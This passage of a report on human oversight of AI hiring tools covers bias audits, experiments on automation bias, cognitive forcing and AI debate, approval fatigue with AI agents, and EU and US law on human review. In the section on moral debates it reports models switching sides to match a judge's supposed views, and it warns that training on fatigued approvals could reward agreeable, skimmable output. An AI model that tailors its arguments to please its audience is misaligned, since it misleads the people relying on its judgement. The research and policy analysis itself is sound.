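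The test's most serious limitation is that it misses rules that treat both members of a pair alike. If the tool marks down everyone with a two-year employment gap, changing Ben's name to a woman's will not change the result. But if women more often leave work to care for relatives, the rule will exclude women more often than men. An auditor can find this by comparing outcomes for men and women among real applicants, though someone still has to decide whether the job justifies the rule.

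### Which faults need an audit

The recruiter is still the only person likely to notice some faults. Amazon's résumé-ranking model learned to mark down the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and a reviewer could have caught this if the tool had accurately highlighted the word. Other faults cannot be detected from a single case.

| Fault | Can the recruiter find it in one case? | What kind of audit can find it? |
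|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact about an applicant | Yes, by checking the résumé | A check of sampled cases against the documents |
| A relevant circumstance that the model ignored | Yes, if she knows about it | Rarely any |
| Open use of gender or race | Yes, if the explanation is accurate | A paired test |
| A small preference for some names | No | A paired test |
| Use of a proxy, such as a college | Seldom | A paired test that varies the proxy, or a comparison of outcomes |
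| A uniform rule that excludes more of one group | She can question the rule but can't measure its effect | A comparison of outcomes |

An outside group can run paired tests on a secret model if the supplier lets it submit résumés, but comparing outcomes requires the employer's own records. Those records must show which group each applicant belongs to, and many employers may not have collected that information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that an audit should examine an organisation's procedures and records as well as its algorithm. For a hiring tool, those records include the recruiter's decisions to override it.

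## What makes human review more accurate?

An audit can show that a hiring tool is biased, but someone still has to decide which applicants to interview. A recruiter who checks the tool's rankings improves them only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Researchers have tried to help reviewers do this by changing when they see the machine's answer, showing them evidence, having two AIs debate the answer, and limiting how much they review. Nearly all the tests used questions with known answers, so it is less clear which of these methods would help with value judgements, such as how much an applicant's employment gap should matter.

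### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern.

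The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The last two rows come from a summary of the 2024 results in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

| People with an AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
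| The better of the two, where that was the people | +0.46 | |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | |

These averages don't show how often a combination wins, and they are a poor forecast for any one employer because, according to the update, about 94% of the variation between results comes from real differences between the experiments. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because luck helps decide whether the person or the AI does better alone. Approving a ranked list is a decision, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the 2024 review found losses when people and AI made decisions together but gains when they created content together.

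A short calculation shows why a reviewer finds it hard to improve on a good machine. Suppose a tool is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes and spoils a share s of its right answers. After review, the share of right answers is:

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Review raises accuracy only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). The recruiter in the invented example corrected 60% of the bad rankings and spoiled 5% of the good ones, so her c/s was 12. She would improve the results of any tool that is right less than about 92% of the time and worsen those of a more accurate one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) works out conditions of this kind and checks them on seven clinical datasets. Its conditions also require the AI to correct the person's mistakes, and it uses the term "dominance trap" for what happens when the AI is very accurate.

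A better tool may also make the reviewer worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. An article in the medical journal JAMA, quoted in Medical Economics, concludes that where AI alone is consistently better than people, having people correct its errors will probably make the results worse. That conclusion holds if all errors count equally and reviewers can't get better at finding them. But an employer may accept a few more ordinary misjudgements to prevent one flagrantly unfair rejection, and reviewers can sometimes improve.

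Feedback seems to be one way to make human review more accurate. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in the 2024 review. When the AI explained its output, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone if people also learned whether their decisions were right, and to fall short if they didn't. This makes sense because people can learn which explanations to trust only by finding out which ones misled them. But studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, and the paper recommends experiments that vary feedback directly. Recruiters seldom learn whether their decisions were right.

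### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's. The recruiter would score Ben's application before the software showed its ranking, which should stop the ranking from anchoring the score. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that such designs can reduce over-reliance. The earlier experiment on judging a defendant's guilt also suggested this.

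A later trial with physicians found no benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The team told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave the physicians another clue that the system was malfunctioning.

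Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others had to listen, classify the sound and state their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

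The physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer had about the same initial accuracy in every block. In the last block, the AI was wrong about every recording, so any physician who changed an answer to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the blocks, faster than their trust in the system, although the accuracy of those answers didn't fall. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 did when asked directly.

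The trial doesn't show that cognitive forcing does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and the gap in the last block comes to little more than one recording per physician. The blocks always ran in the same order, and a real system would seldom go from excellent to always wrong within 40 cases. The result does suggest a limit to cognitive forcing. Recording a first view protects a reviewer from anchoring, but she can still abandon that view if she thinks the machine is more accurate, and the 96% figure gave the physicians a reason to think so.

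A recruiter who knows why Ben left work may be better placed to judge him, because she has information the model lacks and can explain why she disagrees. Her employer can also use the record of her first score to see how far the model moved her. Schlicker and colleagues add that deciding first may preserve skill, though it takes extra time. People may resist deciding first, however. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites early evidence that users may prefer systems that do less to reduce over-reliance.

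### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested different kinds of help for human raters. They built an AI that checked whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters.

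Next, the team sent the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about to human raters and kept the AI's verdict on the rest. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. This raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%, about 30 more correct answers than the AI gave alone. The method depends on the AI being more accurate when it is more confident.

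Jain and colleagues then ran ten experiments at the same time, with about 72 raters in each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how accurate raters were on the low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
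| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than alone |
| Two opposing cases from the AI | About the same as alone | About the same as alone |

Showing raters the complete output helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Only the search results and quotations helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. They gave raters evidence to judge from without suggesting a conclusion. Raters may have ignored the two opposing arguments.

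When raters saw quotations, their majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%. Part of that gain probably came from practice, because the team compared these raters with an unassisted group from an earlier round, and many of the later raters had done the task before. By a third round, unassisted raters' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing raters the complete output with its confidence score significantly reduced it. An employer that tests a review tool on new staff may therefore choose a design that hinders them once they are experienced.

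For Ben, the equivalent would be a screen that shows the relevant lines of his résumé and his explanation of the gap, without a score or a rank. This seems worth trying because the recruiter would still weigh the evidence herself. Dividing the work by the AI's confidence is harder to apply here, because nobody can check whether a model's confidence in a value judgement is a good guide to anything. Jain and colleagues argue that people will always be needed because they are by definition more accurate about human preferences. This is true of what a person likes, but it is less obvious that people are more accurate about what is fair.

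### Arguments for both answers

People who expect a machine to be right tend to notice evidence that supports its answer. Recchia and colleagues tested whether arguments for both sides would counter this tendency. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right. It had picked the right answer to three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

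After talking to the chatbot, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, people who had read both arguments did significantly better. The team hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The finding is consistent with the DeepMind experiments, where showing raters the AI's complete output, which made the case for a single answer, misled them when that answer was wrong.

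In a second experiment, the researchers gave people far more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online after reading the AI's answer. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that the AI had written to help them check its claims. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. The AI was right 75% of the time, so up to 16 hours of research per person produced no gain in accuracy over accepting every AI answer. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

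Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study with more encouraging results. They suspect that its participants did well partly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and following the model when they didn't. That works only while people know things the model doesn't. Recruiters still often do, because an applicant can tell them something that isn't in the file.

### AI debate

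In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge could recognise the right answer even without being able to find it alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The team arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Judges answered a specific question, read a debate and answered again. Some got a different question on the same topic the second time, and others questioned a single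 AI that argued for one answer instead of reading a debate.

| | Right before | Right after | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

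The debate may have helped the judges on this question, but they were not clearly better than guessing afterwards. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 judges had guessed between the two answers, they would have got 53 or more right about one time in eleven. The group also began below 50%, so judges who changed their answers at random would have tended to improve.

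Carro and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that the benefit carries over to related questions. They base it on judges ending up about equally accurate in both conditions, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The judges' accuracy on the related questions was also not significantly above guessing.

The votes, which the team calculated afterwards from judges' separate answers, produced the highest accuracy of all. Discussion did not improve accuracy. In the groups that talked after reading a debate, 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This evidence suggests that an employer with three recruiters would do better to collect their scores separately than to have them discuss the candidates. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared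 with 61% for all judges, so doubtful cases could go to a second reviewer.

Debate worked less reliably when language models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant. A company that replaced its human judges with a cheaper model could not assume that debate would still help.

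### Debates about moral questions

An earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025), tested debate on questions without a right answer. The researchers collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, asked four models for their position on each, and selected the 145 on which every model kept its answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other, with a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

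In some debates, a model read a description of the judge before choosing which side to defend. The team had written the description so that the judge seemed to disagree with the model. In one case, the model put duty above revenge, and the description made the judge a vindictive person who favoured taking the law into one's own hands. The models often switched to the judge's supposed side, but seldom switched when they had no description. A recruiter who lets a model know that she dislikes employment gaps might therefore hear a good case against Ben from a model that would otherwise have defended him.

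The debates seemed to matter less than the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues think its existing views largely explain this. Some positions are also easier to defend, which would produce the same consistency. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second. Models won more often when they argued for their own position, but another model that compared single arguments rated those against the debater's own position as clearer and more relevant.

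These results don't show whether debate improves moral judgement. The team had no answer key, so it couldn't measure accuracy, and no person judged a debate.

### Workload, practice and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing weakens the abilities it requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, the "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. Their remedies include compulsory breaks, moving people between reviewing and unassisted work, and sharing long tasks among several people. They also propose that the person who approves a decision should not benefit from approving it, which would rule out a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly.

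The evidence on lost skill is still limited. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a study of 1,443 screening procedures that doctors performed without AI. Their detection rate fell by about six percentage points after they got used to working with it. Some experts suspect that fatigue contributed, because the doctors were also doing more procedures. By contrast, the DeepMind raters got better at fact-checking with practice, though the task was new to them. Together, these results suggest that employers should have recruiters rank some applications without the tool, both for practice and to learn how well they do on their own.

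An organisation can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the machine's output and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break or retraining. A reviewer may miss one because she is tired or because the error was hard to spot. Measuring one person's catch rate reliably also takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%.

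Planted errors can test value judgements only where the unfairness is plain. The employer could copy Ben's application, change his name to a foreign one and move it ten places down the list, then see whether the recruiter objects. It couldn't plant an error about how much a two-year gap should count, because it has no agreed answer to compare with hers. It could still show her the same case twice, months apart, to see whether she treats it the same way.

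Time records can also point to failing attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether the reviewer has stopped asking for more information. Either change could also mean that she has become better at her job. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to improve the measure once it affects them. For example, a recruiter who knows that her employer is watching her override rate can easily overturn a few good rankings to raise it.

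### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Many agents ask a person's permission before certain steps. A hiring agent might ask to open the applicants' files, discard incomplete applications, email Anna an invitation and send Ben a rejection. The recruiter must now approve a long series of actions, most of them harmless.

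Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. This fits what others have observed in reviewers of reliable systems, but theirs is a position paper with no new experiment or approval rate. An approval rate alone would be hard to interpret. If a recruiter approves 97 of 100 requests, either the agent made 97 good requests or she stopped reading them. Employers would have to plant some bad requests to tell the difference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It found that people varied how closely they watched an agent according to the risk, their trust in it and the time they had.

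Developers may treat approvals as a sign of quality and use them to train the next version of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues fear that training on tired reviewers' approvals would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even less careful. This is plausible, since models trained on ratings from people who like agreeable answers tend to become more agreeable, but nobody has yet shown it happening with agents.

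The most common proposal is to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes on long tasks. It recommends setting checkpoints according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and reviewing actions in batches. Mitchell and colleagues also favour batches, because a reviewer can judge related actions better together. The recruiter could see all the proposed rejections on one screen, where it might be obvious that most of the candidates had employment gaps.

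The Singapore recommendations would also let developers relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. If proof means a long run of approvals, reviewers who approve actions out of fatigue would help an agent gain more freedom. Independent checks on a sample of the agent's actions would be stronger evidence. Sorting actions by risk raises a different problem for value judgements, because an important judgement may be part of a step that looks harmless. Sending Ben's rejection would need approval, but the decision to read only applications without gaps might be treated as routine filing.

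### Remedies tested on value judgements

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on questions of fairness. The closest tests are the earlier experiments on hiring and lending, in which the researchers decided in advance what counted as a fair result.

| Remedy | Questions with known answers | Value judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Fewer wrong agreements in early studies; no gain for physicians | Not tested in these studies |
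| Evidence without a verdict | Helped new fact-checkers, but not practised ones | Not tested |
| Arguments for both answers | No overall gain; helped when the AI was wrong | Not tested |
| AI debate | Gain on the debated question only | Tested with a model as judge, without a measure of accuracy |
| An association test before reading résumés | Not applicable | 13% more choices against the stereotype |
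| Telling lenders about a model's biased record | Not applicable | Helped when they also saw a chart and learned which universities had mostly female students |
| Planted errors, batches and breaks | Proposals, without results for AI agents | Proposals |

The results from tasks with known answers should carry over to the factual part of a review, such as checking whether Ben has the database experience that the model's output lists as missing. They are weaker evidence about how well reviewers weigh the facts. Separate votes, for example, improve accuracy by cancelling out individual mistakes, but they would not help Ben if all three recruiters disliked employment gaps.

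Without known correct answers, researchers could compare review designs by how often recruiters change their minds when they reconsider a case with more time and the applicant's own account. The employer would also have to compare outcomes between groups to catch any prejudice that remains after careful thought.

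## What does the law expect of a human reviewer?

An employer in the European Union has legal reasons to have a person review a hiring tool's output, whether or not that person improves the results. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require that people can oversee the riskier AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Neither law specifies how many of the machine's errors a reviewer must catch.

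### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as of July 2026, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

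The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column applies each clause to the recruiter.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the provider tested it on few people with career breaks |
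| 4(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Remember that seeing the ranking first may sway her |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Move Ben up the list, or rank the applicants herself |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop it safely | Halt it before it emails the rejections |

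Clause 4(b) names automation bias and concerns the overseer's awareness of it. A recruiter can understand the bias well and still approve a bad list.

The fifth paragraph is stricter, but covers only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 40 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 get past both, but if the second checker trusts the first, all 40 do. National or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate, though a false match can do great harm in those areas.

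Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic records for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart can't show whether the person named has the time or authority to change a ranking.

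These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. One reason, according to the text the Council of the EU adopted, was that the technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply were late. The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but softened a related duty. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI; previously they had to ensure it.

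### Article 22 of the GDPR

Until December 2027, the main EU rule on human review of Ben's application is Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

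If a recruiter takes a real part in the decision, it is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, under which the recruiter's involvement is a "token gesture" unless she has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when deciding on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment to mean that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision rests decisively on it, even when a person at the bank has full power to decide otherwise. On that reading, Article 22 would still apply if a recruiter could overrule the ranking but in practice always followed it. Corrêa and colleagues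 describe the judgment more loosely, as requiring human involvement that is significant and capable of influencing the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier's version is harder for an employer to satisfy, because it depends on how the reviewer uses her authority.

An employer could comply with the AI Act and still break the GDPR. A well-designed interface and a trained recruiter may satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, but if the ranking still decides who gets an interview, Ben could argue that a machine made the decision. He would struggle to prove it, since outsiders can rarely establish who really decided. Article 22 of the GDPR may also change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in 2025 in a separate package on data. The law firm Freshfields expected agreement on that package in the first half of 2027.

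The EDPS's September 2025 paper explains how reviewers come to have only nominal authority, though it does not interpret Article 22. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had little freedom to do so in practice, because they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check the notices but had targets for how many went out, which gave them a reason to check badly. A law that required only a competent reviewer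 with formal authority would not have addressed either problem.

The EDPS recommends that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and protect people accordingly. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This doesn't prove that the officers had stopped thinking, since they would also often agree with a good system. But under a presumption of automation, the police, not the victims, would have to prove whether officers were exercising judgement.

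### American rules

American law on human review varies by state and city. California's privacy regulator completed rules in 2025 on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To stay outside them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who read only the software's ranking of applicants would not meet this test. The test resembles the European guidance on Article 22 but is more specific about what the reviewer must look at.

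New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, takes a different approach. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and it must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. This can reveal patterns that no recruiter could see in one list, but it does nothing for an applicant like Ben, whose complaint concerns his own circumstances. The rules also cover only tools whose output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules human conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by giving its recruiters enough say, just as human involvement can remove a protection under the GDPR.

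### Who must counter automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU provision to mention a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that it makes the provider responsible for automation bias, when the employer should be responsible instead or as well. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the employer controls the recruiter's workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much she relies on the machine. Yet Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Corrêa and colleagues add that the Act doesn't oblige the provider and employer to cooperate before the employer starts using the system, so the provider may choose oversight measures without knowing how the employer will use it.

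Laux and Ruschemeier answer their own criticism by reading the two articles together. If automation bias is important enough to appear in Article 14, they argue, the "competence, training and support" that an employer must provide should include protection against it. They consider this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

A provider might also do the minimum and add a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. That seems the better reading, since a warning can leave recruiters' decisions unchanged. But a provider worried about penalties could then design the interface to make recruiters doubt every ranking, and they would overturn more of the good ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this because they preferred human mistakes to a transfer of power to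 machines. Applicants who lose interviews to needless overrides might disagree.

### How could anyone prove a breach?

A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To impose one for breaching clause 4(b), an authority would need evidence of what reviewers were thinking. One bad decision proves little, because a recruiter may approve a wrong ranking after careful thought. Researchers detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect recreating those conditions for a court case would usually cost too much. They think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could examine what the provider told reviewers about the bias, and use time stamps to see whether reviewers approved lists too quickly to have read them.

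The other difficulty is that a claim of bias presupposes an unbiased answer. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring tool's provider promises to meet the 80% rule. The tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold. The list is unfair by the provider's own standard, but a recruiter may look at the candidates and judge it fair. EU discrimination law doesn't settle the matter with a fixed percentage, because courts look at the context. If the recruiter approves the list, the numbers alone can't show whether she deferred to the machine or made a reasonable judgement. With so few applicants, the gap could also easily be due to chance.

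Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to reject good advice. The legal duty would then change as the evidence changed. They acknowledge that industry may capture the standard-setting process, and that the research itself is uncertain. Under their proposal, an authority could still check, for example, whether a provider had considered known remedies, without having to establish what a particular recruiter was thinking.

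### Can a human reviewer legitimise a bad system?

Green (2022) raises a more fundamental objection to oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies. He argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms without fixing them. He proposes that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

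The structure of the law gives Green's argument some support. Under Article 22, adding a reviewer takes a decision out of the prohibition, so an employer benefits legally from having one even if she changes nothing. The AI Act has a similar gap. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider can declare a listed system not to be high-risk in some cases where it only supports a human assessment, even though automation bias may let the system determine the outcome. This exemption probably wouldn't cover Ben's case, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal histories very likely counts as profiling.

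Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it was never meant to be the only safeguard. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and oversight is for the risks that remain. The EDPS takes this position and says that systems which violate fundamental rights should be banned rather than left for reviewers to correct. This answers Green only if regulators enforce the other requirements strictly and don't relax them because a person is checking the output.

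Reviewers may also be harmed by taking the blame for a system's failures. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted its driver to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for her to react. She was also watching a television programme on her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. American investigators criticised both her inattention and Uber's failure to design a system that guarded against it.

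A recruiter could end up in the same position. She has twenty minutes for forty résumés and had no say in buying the software, but her name is on the list if an applicant sues. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, which gives her some protection from regulators, but her employer can still blame her. Corrêa and colleagues call the appointed overseers the weakest link and argue that the Act pays too little attention to how employers organise their work. They think employers, who are free to organise oversight, should also have to work out the overseer's tasks and test them before assigning them to her.

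In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) also thinks the law focuses too much on one person and one machine. She argues that a professional's ability to oversee a system depends on her relationships with colleagues, developers and the people her decisions affect. A recruiter who used to ask a colleague about a difficult application may now ask the software instead, and lose the disagreement that would have sharpened her judgement. The "support" that Article 26 requires might include time to consult colleagues.

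### Someone to answer for the decision

Corrêa and colleagues argue for having a human reviewer. Software has no legal personality, so a court can't order it to compensate anyone, and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it. A person can also show empathy, which lets her consider circumstances that the system's rules leave out. A teacher, for example, might take into account that a failing pupil is caring for younger siblings.

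The liability argument is weaker than it looks, because the employer is already a legal person. Ben could sue the company whether or not anyone reviewed the ranking, and the company can pay damages more easily than a recruiter can. Naming an individual does add a person who must be able to explain this decision and can change it.

The reviewer is most useful when she hears an appeal. An applicant who appeals brings information that was missing from the file, such as why he left work, and draws attention to one case among many. Appeals also allow more time per case. Twenty minutes for forty résumés is 30 seconds each, but if five rejected applicants appeal, an extra hour gives each of them 12 minutes. Appeals would work better if someone who hadn't approved the original list heard them and considered the applicant's account before seeing the score.

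But appeals can't replace other checks. Few people will challenge a rejection if they don't know software ranked them, which is why the duty to inform applicants matters. Someone the tool marked down slightly because of her name has no reason to suspect it. The EDPS suggests collecting complaints across many cases to look for patterns, but the people who complain may not be typical of those the system harmed.

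### Requiring proof that oversight works

Critics and defenders could both accept a rule that organisations must show their oversight works. The Parliament Magazine's article proposed making randomised trials part of the conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale. Article 14 contains no such requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. The EDPS wants standard measures of how well oversight performs, which would let regulators compare results.

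The pass mark would have to depend on the tool's accuracy. If the tool is right 95% of the time and all errors count equally, reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if they correct bad rankings at more than 19 times the rate at which they spoil good ones. A regulator might accept a lower ratio for severe errors such as racial discrimination, but would have to decide in advance how much worse those are than other errors.

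One drawback of putting the trial in the conformity assessment is that providers of hiring tools carry out this assessment themselves, before sale. They would judge the results of their own trial, using reviewers who don't have the workload or managers of a real personnel department. Each employer would then need to run a smaller version of the trial with its own recruiters, and repeat it after a major update to the model. Small employers would struggle to do this alone, so regulators might have to let them pool their results.

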